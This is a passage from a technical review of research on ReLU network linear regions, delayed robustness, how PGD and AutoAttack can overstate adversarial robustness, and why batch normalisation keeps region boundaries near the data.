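Muthivhi and van Zyl attribute the difference to the training objectives. Altered versions of an image can share an activation pattern, which merges regions, while pushing different images apart splits them. The comparison of SupCon and SimCLR fits this explanation best. When SupCon reached SimCLR's accuracy, it had about 7,200 regions, compared with 4,297 for SimCLR. But MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR even though both are contrastive, and it trained in batches of 64 instead of 256. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, BYOL had more than twice as many regions as SimCLR, which reverses the expected order. Learning rates also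 differed between methods, and Zhang and Wu's results show that the learning rate alone can change the regions substantially.

An early fall followed by a rise is the most common pattern across these studies, although the reinforcement-learning policies show only a gradual rise on the fixed path. The evidence that boundaries move away from the data late in training is much narrower. It comes from long training runs and measurements close to individual data points, and the clearest pictures of where the boundaries go come from small MNIST classifiers.

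A fall in the number of regions can also mean that training has gone wrong. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that normally prevents collapse, a failure in which the network gives every image nearly the same representation. By about step 150, only about 5% of the original regions remained. The spread of the representations, a standard warning sign, didn't start to decline steadily until about step 400. The network had large regions around its data because it was losing the ability to distinguish images.

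## Does robustness rise when region boundaries leave the data?

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. A small transformer learning modular addition, for example, may get every training question right within a few thousand steps but fail on new ones until tens of thousands of steps later.

Humayun and colleagues found that robustness can show the same delay, which they called delayed robustness, even in networks whose test accuracy rises at the usual time. They attacked the test images with PGD throughout training. Robust accuracy stayed low while test accuracy levelled off, and rose only much later. They attribute the rise to the new arrangement of regions because it came during region migration, when region boundaries leave the data. Experiments by other groups support the late rise, but the strongest tests use much smaller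 perturbations, and growing margins could also explain the rise.

### The original curves

The clearest example is a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 from ordinary initial weights. Its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly equalled its test accuracy by about 200,000. A small fully connected network on MNIST also started to become robust at around 10,000 steps, when its neuron count began to fall for the second time. Humayun and colleagues saw late rises in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on Imagenette, and in a GPT-style transformer whose token embeddings they perturbed by up to 0.03. In their experiments, the second fall in the count always came before the rise in robustness.

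Many things change slowly late in training, so a single rise in robustness could easily coincide with region boundaries moving away from the data. The MNIST network with enlarged initial weights gives better evidence because its robust accuracy rose and fell in cycles, and region boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary at each peak. This repeated agreement is hard to dismiss as coincidence, though some third quantity could still cause both.

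The size of the effect on CIFAR-10 is surprising. The radii ran from 0.03 to 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest radius is 7.65/255, close to the customary 8/255, where ordinary training usually gives no robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 whose accuracy fell from 97.5% on unperturbed test images to 0% under 25-step PGD at 8/255. A ResNet or wide ResNet trained on PGD examples of the same size had 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best published defence in the comparison had 61.5%. An undefended network whose accuracy fell only slightly under attack would therefore rival methods designed for robustness.

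The missing batch normalisation and the long training may explain part of the difference, and input scaling could explain more. Many networks take standardised images, in which each colour channel has been divided by its standard deviation, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.03 in those units is about 2/255 in the original pixels. PGD may also have failed to find perturbations that existed.

### What brings the rise forward or delays it

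Humayun and colleagues changed one training choice at a time and recorded how the timing shifted:

| Change | Network and data | Rise in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 | GPT-style transformer, Shakespeare | earlier |
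| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Batch normalisation added | convolutional and ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | much later or absent |

"Earlier" here means after fewer steps. With a batch size of 512, each step uses eight times as many images as with 64, so the larger batch may not save any computation. A network trained on 60,000 images becomes robust in fewer steps than one trained on 1,000, even though at the same step and batch size it has seen each image a sixtieth as often. Delayed robustness therefore doesn't depend on a fixed number of passes over the same images.

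The table also mixes two kinds of evidence. For width and weight decay on MNIST, the underlying plots track the neuron count, which shows when regions migrated but does not directly show when robust accuracy rose.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, has a less regular effect than the table suggests. Humayun and colleagues write that it can make region migration happen earlier or later, depending on the amount, and that strong weight decay can remove the second fall. In ordinary grokking, however, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) describe weight decay in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* as the most reliable way to make a network generalise late instead of never. Late generalisation and late robustness may therefore have partly different causes.

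The benefit of depth may not be general either. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks with two layers eventually generalised, after an average delay of 72,000 steps, but none of the five networks with four layers did so within 400,000 steps. With eight layers, residual connections and layer normalisation, three of five generalised after an average of about 33,000 steps. These experiments measured test accuracy, not robustness, but they show that adding layers can also prevent a late transition if the network becomes hard to train.

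### How PGD can overstate robustness late in training

Long training can make PGD weaker without making the network more robust. The reason lies in the gradient that PGD follows. Suppose r is the correct class, p_r is the probability that the network assigns to it, and A_r is its row of the slope matrix. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

(p_r − 1) A_r + Σ p_s A_s,

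where the sum runs over all other classes s. The first term lowers the score of the correct class and the sum raises the scores of its rivals.

Computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format, float32, with about seven significant digits. Prieto and colleagues point out that adding a small enough number to 1 in this format leaves 1 unchanged. If the correct class leads the others by more than about 17, their combined probability is so small that the computer rounds p_r to exactly 1, and the first term becomes zero.

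This can move an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the correct class has the score 20 + 300x, the only other class has the score 100x, and the attack starts at x = 0. The predicted class changes at x = −0.1, so the attack should lower x. But without the first term, the gradient contains only the other class's slope, which is positive. PGD therefore raises x, and the margin grows. If the margin exceeds about 100, the other class's probability also rounds to zero, and PGD doesn't change x.

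Margins of this size are common in networks that train for a long time. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep reducing the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up all its scores. Prieto and colleagues found that parameter updates came to point mostly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a constant moves neither the region boundaries nor the decision boundary, so true robustness stays the same, though accuracy under PGD may rise.

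Networks trained with squared error are less prone to this problem because their outputs are trained toward fixed targets, so larger scores eventually increase the loss. Fahradyan and colleagues report using squared error for their MNIST networks, following Humayun and colleagues. Large scores are therefore an unlikely explanation for the late rise on MNIST.

But region migration can keep PGD from finding a vulnerability. The earlier one-input network, f(x) = ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1, has its decision boundary at 0 for both values of k used here, and the data points are at −1 and 1. For k = 0.8, the slope at both points is 0.8, and PGD with a radius of 1.1 changes both predictions. For k = 2, the region boundaries have moved from ±1.25 to ±0.5. The slope at both points is now zero, so PGD stays where it started. Robust accuracy measured by PGD at this radius would rise from 0% to 100%,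 even though neither point is farther from the decision boundary.

Gomes's comparison of accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255 shows how much the choice of attack can matter in practice. The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction of the gradient's sign.

| Network | No attack | One step | PGD, 25 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
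| ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with clipped updates | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

In the first two rows, accuracy under the one-step attack is forty percentage points higher after the longer training, but the stronger attacks still succeed on every image, so using only the one-step attack would give a false impression of delayed robustness. The two runs may also differ in other ways, given the gap in ordinary accuracy. In the third row, the only change to ordinary training was a limit on the gradients used to update the parameters, and this made 25-step PGD miss some perturbations. Results from ten-step PGD on a network trained for 200,000 steps therefore need to be checked with a stronger attack.

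### The same curves under AutoAttack

Humayun and colleagues include one such check in an appendix, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack also rises while a network groks. Fahradyan and colleagues repeated the experiment much more widely. They mainly studied massive activations, a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest, but also tracked accuracy, robust accuracy and the neuron count throughout training. Their vision transformers treat each patch of an image as a token. Pythia is a family of language models with saved checkpoints from all stages of training.

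| Network | Data | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Residual perceptron (fully connected, with skip connections) | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Tiny, a vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small, a vision transformer | Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| Small GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01, in embedding space |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile, a large text collection | 0.001, in embedding space |

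Robust accuracy rose in all of them as the count fell. This is good evidence that the late rise isn't just an artefact of PGD. One of AutoAttack's PGD variants divides the margin by another difference between scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio. AutoAttack's random search, Square, needs no gradient, so it can leave a flat area.

However, the attack was weaker than usual. Fahradyan and colleagues gave each gradient-based attack 10 steps and five restarts, whereas AutoAttack normally uses 100 steps. Square had 2,000 attempts per image instead of the usual 5,000. Having fewer steps and attempts matters less at a small radius, because there is less space to search, but the attack could still have missed some perturbations.

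The small radius is a bigger limitation. Fahradyan and colleagues don't state how they scaled their images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their radius of 0.0025 is about 0.64/255, and the customary 8/255 is about 12.5 times larger. If they standardised the images, the customary radius is about 50 times larger. Under either scaling, the radius is smaller than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in a standard 8-bit image, so the original is the only such image within it. On MNIST, their radius of 0.03 is a tenth of the commonly used 0.3.

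A rise in robust accuracy at 0.0025 means that the decision boundary has moved away from images that were extremely close to it. All of these images could still be vulnerable at 8/255. Humayun and colleagues reported that robust accuracy nearly equaled ordinary accuracy at much larger radii, but that result hasn't been tested as broadly with AutoAttack.

Results from trained networks in a later experiment by Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the remaining vulnerability is large. ViT Tiny classified 71.88% of images correctly, but AutoAttack left 39.84% of its predictions unchanged. If the radius was again 0.0025, perturbations too small for an image file to store changed about 60% of the predictions. The small GPT kept 59.38% of its predictions and Pythia 160M kept 6.64%.

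Even these tiny perturbations, like the larger ones Humayun and colleagues used, go well beyond the neighbourhood in which the boundaries were counted. For ResNet18, Fahradyan and colleagues counted boundaries within an ℓ2 radius of 0.001, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0025 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.139.

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it on attacked images for at most one epoch. The combined network resisted AutoAttack's gradient-based components, and 50-step PGD with five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. An attack designed for the network succeeded almost every time, so several gradient-based attacks can fail together. Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free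 attack, was partly effective, which is why including it matters. The gradient masking came from a special training procedure, so there is no particular reason to expect it in an ordinarily trained ResNet18.

### Language models

The evidence from language models is weaker because Fahradyan and colleagues tested the small GPT and Pythia only with attacks that need informative gradients. They used Square, which doesn't use gradients, only on images.

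The effect of a fixed perturbation radius in embedding space also depends on the size of the embeddings. Pixel values have known limits, but the size of token embeddings is learned during training. Suppose all embeddings double in size. In a transformer that normalises its inputs before each block, the first block would receive almost the same values as before, but a perturbation of 0.001 would have half its previous effect. Robust accuracy could then rise without any change in how the model processes text. Reporting the radius relative to the typical embedding size at each checkpoint would remove this ambiguity.

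In Pythia 1.4B, the largest activations grew and the count fell as robustness to embedding perturbations increased. Fahradyan and colleagues report the same trend in other sizes of Pythia. These changes came relatively early in training, without the long delay seen in small image classifiers. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training data is so much larger, which fits the effect of more data in the table by Humayun and colleagues.

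The early timing makes the curves harder to interpret. A prediction counts towards robust accuracy only if it is correct before the attack, so robust accuracy can rise simply because the model gets better at predicting the next token. This can explain part of the rise in a language model that is still improving, but not a later rise in a small classifier whose test accuracy levelled off long ago. Adversarial consistency, the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, would be a useful second curve.

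### Earlier evidence that longer training helps

Two earlier studies measured robustness after networks had fitted their training data, without looking at regions. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why it might improve. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property. To compare such networks fairly, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin on the training data by the weights' overall size:

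normalised margin = (smallest margin) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ is the list of all weights. Making the weights larger without changing their proportions has no effect on this number. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, under an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the margin of the network with rescaled weights changes by at most β per unit of distance, every training example is at least (normalised margin)/β from the decision boundary.

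They tested the prediction on MNIST with a convolutional network that had biases only in its first layer. They used plain stochastic gradient descent and raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to keep training from slowing down:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
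| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Robust accuracy on test images improved from epoch 38 to epoch 935 for ℓ2 radii above about 0.2, while test accuracy hardly changed. This effect was named delayed robustness more than four years later. Lyu and Li used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the scores directly and so avoids the rounding problem in the softmax. They also varied the attack's settings and found the same ordering of the networks. Their result suggests that late gains in robustness aren't specific to Adam, which they didn't use.

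Robustness didn't grow as much as the normalised margin, which increased about 21-fold. Between epochs 935 and 10,000 the margin more than doubled, but robust accuracy on the training images improved little or not at all at some radii. Lyu and Li suggest that β, the sensitivity in the bound, may also have changed.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets until well after the networks had fit the training data. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves to where the current affine map predicts a change of class. The perturbations it needed grew late in training. In their measure of perturbation size, the median gain was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452, so a few combinations of network and dataset account for much of the average improvement.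 These networks used batch normalisation, which prevented or greatly delayed the rise in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. The gains may have been too small to detect in robust accuracy at radii of 0.03 or more.

Papyan and colleagues connect the improvement to neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up with nearly the same last-layer activations and the class averages spread out evenly. That would be a third explanation, alongside region migration and margin growth. But neural collapse isn't necessary for robustness. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports strong collapse after standard adversarial training but none after TRADES, which also produces robust networks.

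### Timing and cause

The length of the delay depends heavily on the optimiser. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin in Lyu and Li's experiment was only 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, less than a sixth of the margin with their faster schedule. Prieto and colleagues built an optimiser that removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights. On modular arithmetic, networks trained this way generalised with almost no delay, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. These results concern margins and test accuracy rather than robustness, but they make it plausible that robustness rises late mainly because training slows once the loss is small.

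Rounding can also end the process early. In float32, the same error that makes PGD unreliable sets the gradients of some training examples to zero. Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when this happened to a large share of examples, and that using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed it. They think the late robustness that Humayun and colleagues observed reflects the margin growth that Lyu and Li describe. If so, numerical precision could determine how far robustness rises, whatever happens to the regions.

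Experiments that change the supposed cause are more informative than observations of timing. *GrokAlign* (2025) measures how closely the network's Jacobian at a training point aligns with the point itself. A late increase in this alignment coincided with the onset of robustness, and adding a loss term that encourages alignment made robustness appear much sooner. This suggests that the slope at the data matters, not only the distance to the nearest region boundary. However, the experiment measured robustness with random noise on 39,998 input values irrelevant to the label, and random noise is much easier to resist than a perturbation chosen to cause an error.

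The safe radius m/(s + J) derived earlier helps separate the explanations. In this formula, m is the margin, s is the size of its slope at the input, and J is the largest change in slope within the radius. Multiplying the scores by a constant scales m, s and J equally, so the bound does not change. Margin growth in Lyu and Li's sense can raise m relative to s. Moving region boundaries away from the data lowers J, but only for radii that do not reach the places where the boundaries gather.

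In the one-input network, raising k from 2 to 10 increases the radius that the region's affine map can certify at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, although the decision boundary doesn't move. Region migration alone can therefore make robustness easier to prove without increasing it. In the networks that Fahradyan and colleagues tested, the late rise under AutoAttack suggests that true distances to the decision boundary increased, at least for images very close to it. Recording m and s at the same checkpoints as the count would show whether the margin had grown enough relative to the slope to explain that increase without region migration.

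## Why does batch normalisation keep region boundaries near the data?

When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness either disappeared or came much later. Their explanation is that batch normalisation positions each neuron's boundary relative to the centre of the data, so boundaries can't easily move away. This geometry is well established, but whether it explains the lost robustness is less clear, because other normalisation methods that don't use the centre of the data also make networks more vulnerable.

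### What the formula does to a boundary

Let z = w·u + b be a neuron's pre-activation, where u is the input to its layer. During training, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of z over the current batch, and replaces z with

ẑ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

before the ReLU. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, which start at 1 and 0. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.)

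The neuron switches where ẑ = 0. Write ū for the batch centroid, the average of the layer's inputs over the batch. Then μ = w·ū + b, so the bias b cancels, and the boundary is the hyperplane

w·u = w·ū − (β/γ)σ.

If β = 0, the hyperplane passes through the centroid. Otherwise it is parallel to that hyperplane, at a distance of |β/γ|σ/‖w‖₂ from the centroid. The learned offset β/γ is therefore measured in standard deviations, so the boundary moves outward if the batch spreads out. In deeper layers, the hyperplane lies in the space of the previous layer's outputs, and the corresponding boundary in the input space is bent.

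Neuron 1 of the seven-region network computes z = x₁ + x₂ − 1. For a batch of the four inputs (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4), its pre-activations are 2, 2, 6 and 6, so μ = 4 and σ = 2. The centroid of the inputs is (2.5, 2.5).

| Neuron 1 | Boundary | Distance from centroid | Mean squared distance from the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 2.83 | 10 |
| Normalised, γ = 1, β = 0 | x₁ + x₂ = 5 | 0 | 2 |
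| Normalised, γ = 1, β = 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ = 4 | 0.71 | 2.5 |

Changing the bias from −1 to −100 would move the first boundary to x₁ + x₂ = 100 and leave the other two where they are.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) prove in *Batch Normalization Explained* that the 2 in the second row is the minimum. For given weights and β = 0, subtracting the batch mean puts each hyperplane where its total squared distance from the batch is smallest, because the sum of squared deviations of a set of numbers is smallest around their mean. This calculation doesn't use labels, so the boundaries move towards the data whatever the task.

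The theorem doesn't imply that a boundary comes close to any particular input. In the example, (2, 1) is 1.41 from the boundary in the first two rows. The whole improvement comes from (4, 3) and (3, 4), which were 4.24 away. If the two pairs of inputs belong to different classes, the normalised boundary lies halfway between the classes, which is where region migration would also put it.

To explain high counts near individual images, we also need to know how the pre-activations are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, they are densest around their mean. About 0.8% of inputs then lie within 0.01 standard deviations of a boundary through the centroid, compared with 0.1% for a boundary two standard deviations away. Balestriero and Baraniuk tested for this crowding in a residual network with random weights and found that batch normalisation concentrated the boundaries around CIFAR images,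 but not around random noise with the same mean and variance.

### Counting regions in a window

Qi and colleagues extend the analysis to learned values of β and γ. They count regions in an ℓ∞ window, the box of points that differ from the centroid by at most r in each coordinate. A hyperplane w·u = c cuts this window exactly when

|c − w·ū| < r‖w‖₁.

In the example, ‖w‖₁ = 2. The unnormalised boundary has c = 1 and w·ū = 5, so it cuts only windows with r above 2. With β = 0.5, the normalised boundary cuts every window with r above 0.5.

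The number of cuts alone doesn't determine the number of regions, because hyperplanes can also cross each other inside the window. For hyperplanes in general position in d dimensions, Qi and colleagues prove that

regions = 1 + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_d,

where f₁ is the number of hyperplanes that cut the window and f_k is the number of sets of k hyperplanes that intersect inside it. If three lines cut a window but only one pair crosses inside it, the window has 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 regions.

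With batch normalisation, the formula gives a lower bound on the number of regions in the window, whatever the biases are. Let s_max be the largest standard deviation of any single coordinate over the batch. Since w·u is a weighted sum of coordinates, σ is at most s_max‖w‖₁, so a neuron's hyperplane must cut the window if |β/γ| < r/s_max. The window has at least one region plus one for each such neuron, and a similar condition on pairs and larger sets of neurons guarantees that some of their hyperplanes cross each other inside the window. In the example, s_max is 1.12, so the condition guarantees a cut for r above 0.56, slightly more than the exact threshold of 0.5.

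Without normalisation, no lower bound above 1 on the number of regions in the window can hold for all biases. For any weights and batch, one can set the biases so that every hyperplane misses the window, as neuron 1's does with a bias of −100. The window is then a single region. Training may never produce such biases, so comparing real networks requires experiments.

At the start of training, every β is zero, so all the hyperplanes of a layer pass through one point. With two inputs, 128 lines through a point make only 256 regions, while 128 lines in general position make 8,257. As the β values become slightly different, most pairs of lines cross at separate points near the centroid, and the number of regions can approach that maximum.

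Qi and colleagues trained matched networks on 200 points in the plane for 100 epochs, and counted the regions in a window around the centroid of the data. These are averages over ten runs:

| Data | Hidden layers | Regions without normalisation | Regions with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, five classes | 1 of width 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Gaussian, five classes | 3 of width 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
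| Two interlocking half-moons | 1 of width 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 3 of width 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Uniform random points | 1 of width 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Uniform random points | 5 of width 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

In the single-layer networks, at most 128 lines can cut the window, so having more lines in the window accounts for at most 128 of the additional regions. At least 95% of the additional regions come from lines crossing inside the window.

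Counting regions exactly is impractical for images, so the experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet measured the share of hyperplanes that cut a window as its radius grows. In all three hidden layers examined, this share was at least as high with normalisation as without it for every radius from 0.01 up. At smaller radii, the two shares differed by at most five percentage points, and fewer than 8% of the hyperplanes cut the window in either network. The comparison is cleanest in the first layer, where both networks receive the same inputs. In deeper layers, the activations may differ in scale, so the same radius can be relatively larger in one network than in the other.

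These results show that batch normalisation draws boundaries towards the middle of the data. They are weaker evidence about the surroundings of individual images, because the average of all CIFAR-10 images is a blur that may be far from every one of them, and the windows in the plane are large enough to contain parts of the decision boundary. Qi and colleagues only hypothesise that training generally preserves the higher number of cuts and crossings, and they don't measure robustness.

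### Robustness with and without normalisation

Humayun and colleagues counted the neurons whose boundaries pass close to individual images. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation removed the early fall in this count. The count rose and eventually fell, but stayed higher than in the unnormalised network. In a normalised ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, it kept rising throughout training.

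Other groups had already found that batch normalisation lowers robustness, though they did not look at regions or unusually long training. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) and *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compare the same architectures trained with and without batch normalisation. Each pair of percentages below gives the unnormalised network first. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

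| Study | Network and data | Attack radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 92.6%, 94.5% | 27.1%, 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 87.9%, 88.7% | 52.9%, 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 98.0%, 97.9% | 66.7%, 22.9% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 92.2%, 95.6% | 29.2%, 9.2% |
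| Benz and colleagues | ResNet50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.25 | 71.6%, 76.5% | 28.0%, 19.5% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends on the attack. Neither study used AutoAttack. When Benz and colleagues switched from PGD to the Carlini–Wagner attack, the accuracy of the unnormalised ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 dropped to 17.1%, while that of the normalised one dropped less, to 8.7%. More than half of the gap in the table for ResNet50 comes from perturbations that PGD missed.

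Galloway and colleagues looked for gradient masking by testing ImageNet networks on perturbations made for other networks. Perturbations made on a normalised VGG11 left the unnormalised one with 58.8% accuracy, while perturbations made on the unnormalised VGG11 left the normalised one with 42.4%. They take this to confirm that the normalised network is less robust. But Benz and colleagues found that perturbations made on unnormalised networks transfer better, which could produce the same difference. In fact, perturbations made on the unnormalised VGG11 left an unnormalised VGG13 with slightly lower accuracy than a normalised one (37.8% against 42.9%).

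Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that batch normalisation widens margins, which is hard to reconcile with the measured vulnerability. In their account, the mean and standard deviation change from batch to batch, so the decision boundary jitters during training, and the network has to keep its examples away from it. Adding noise to increase this jitter by about 15% raised a residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.34% to 93.68%, but ordinary accuracy does not measure distance to the decision boundary.

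### Geometry, slope or optimisation

Once training has fixed μ and σ, one can absorb them into the weights and biases to get a network without batch normalisation that has the same regions and robustness. Normalisation can therefore affect robustness only by changing which solution training reaches. We still need to identify which property of that solution makes it vulnerable.

Boundaries near the batch centroid are unlikely to be the main reason batch normalisation lowers robust accuracy. Benz and colleagues also tested layer, instance and group normalisation, which compute their means and standard deviations within a single image and so have no batch centroid. All three lowered robust accuracy in all seven combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 7.2% with layer normalisation and 6.4% with group normalisation, both below the 9.2% with batch normalisation.

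Layer normalisation, on the other hand, doesn't seem to prevent the late rise. Fahradyan and colleagues kept it in their vision transformers and language models, and robust accuracy still rose as the neuron count fell. This fits the geometric account of delayed robustness, since layer normalisation doesn't tie region boundaries to a batch. The support is limited because they trained no transformers without layer normalisation for comparison. They also left batch normalisation out of their ResNet18, citing the earlier result, so they didn't retest it. A normalisation method may well make a network less robust overall and still allow its robustness to improve late in training.

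Slope explains more of the general vulnerability. Batch normalisation multiplies the gradient of a neuron's pre-activation by γ/σ, so it amplifies patterns that vary little between images. If a neuron responds to a fine texture and its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the data, normalisation with γ = 1 makes the neuron 50 times as sensitive. An attacker who changes the original pre-activation by 0.02 then changes the normalised one by 1. The other three methods also divide by a standard deviation, though not separately for each neuron over a batch. Benz and colleagues reach the related conclusion that normalisation makes networks rely more on features that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter.

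Weight decay provides further evidence that slope affects robustness. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels and attacked fully connected networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Weight decay raised robust accuracy from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation, and from 8.6% to 66.2% with batch normalisation in one layer. Smaller weights generally mean gentler slopes, but a normalised layer cancels any rescaling of its incoming weights, so weight decay can't reduce the slope there directly. Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay could remove region migration, so migration is unlikely to have produced these gains, although Galloway and colleagues didn't count regions.

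Their explanation draws on a theoretical result that gradients grow exponentially with depth through many consecutive batch-normalised layers. This explanation is incomplete, since the vulnerable MNIST network in the table has only one normalised layer.

Robustness may depend on how quickly the slope changes as well as on its size. Benz and colleagues compared the direction of the loss gradient at an image with its direction after a small random perturbation. Throughout ordinary training, the two directions were less similar in networks with batch normalisation than in those without it, which would be expected if the perturbation crossed more boundaries or ones where the slope changes more. Under adversarial training, the similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1, and batch normalisation made little difference. A network with batch normalisation can therefore be robust if its training directly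 penalises vulnerability.

Batch normalisation can still interfere with adversarial training for a reason unrelated to region boundaries. When batches contain both clean and attacked images, it uses one mean and one standard deviation for two different distributions. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that removing the clean images improved robustness more than any other change. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) avoids the problem by using networks without normalisation layers.

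The best-supported explanation for the vulnerability of batch-normalised networks is that normalisation steers ordinary training towards solutions whose slopes are too steep, or change too quickly, for their margins. The centroid geometry explains the high boundary counts better than it explains this vulnerability. Balestriero and Baraniuk ran an experiment that suggests a way to separate the two effects. They used batch normalisation only to set the boundaries' starting positions, then froze its statistics and trained as usual, and the networks still learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Nothing in such a network pulls the boundaries back to the centroid during training. If its robustness rose late in training, that would mean continued normalisation, rather than the boundaries' starting positions, prevents this rise in ordinary batch-normalised networks.

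## Does theory predict that fewer boundaries near the data mean more robustness?

Theory links fewer boundaries near the data to more robustness only under conditions that trained networks may not meet. Patel and Montúfar prove that a low density of region boundaries at the data implies small gradients there, if the later layers don't amplify small changes and most neurons aren't too far from switching. But other theorems show that a network can be almost linear around an input and still be easy to attack. They also show that on some data, the kind of training that might explain the late fall in density puts boundaries right next to the examples.

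### What the bounds have in common

In Patel and Montúfar's density, each neuron contributes its gradient length times the density of its shifted bias. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the second factor is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or 4.0 for σ = 0.1. Therefore

LC ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) × Σᵢ E‖∇gᵢ(x)‖.

They also prove an inequality in the opposite direction, with correction terms, and derive their other results from the two inequalities. They assume a fully connected ReLU network with one output, data spread over a bounded part of the input space, and weights that give neighbouring regions different slopes, as almost all weights do.

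The inequality above does not account for where the boundaries are. If they all lie far from the data, the density is close to zero, but the sum of gradient lengths can still be large. Bounds that start from this sum therefore mainly reflect how steep the neurons are.

### Features that vary in few directions

The first of these bounds concerns the features a network learns. The Jacobian of a layer's pre-activations with respect to the input has a rank, which is the number of independent directions in which those pre-activations can move when the input changes slightly. Patel and Montúfar call its average over the data the local rank, LR. They prove that

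LC ≤ n₀G/(σ√(2π)) × Σₗ √LRₗ,

where n₀ is the number of inputs, the sum runs over layers, and G limits how much any layer's pre-activations can stretch a small change to the input. The rows of the Jacobian are the neurons' gradients. If the matrix has rank r and stretches nothing by more than G, its squared entries add up to at most rG², so the gradients can't all be long.

The factor n₀ comes from a step in the proof that can fail when a layer has more than n₀² neurons. For example, the stated bound can be false for a layer with one input and 100 identical neurons. Replacing n₀ with the square root of the layer's width makes the bound hold in every case. It also tightens the bound for an MNIST network of width 200, where the factor drops from 784 to about 14.

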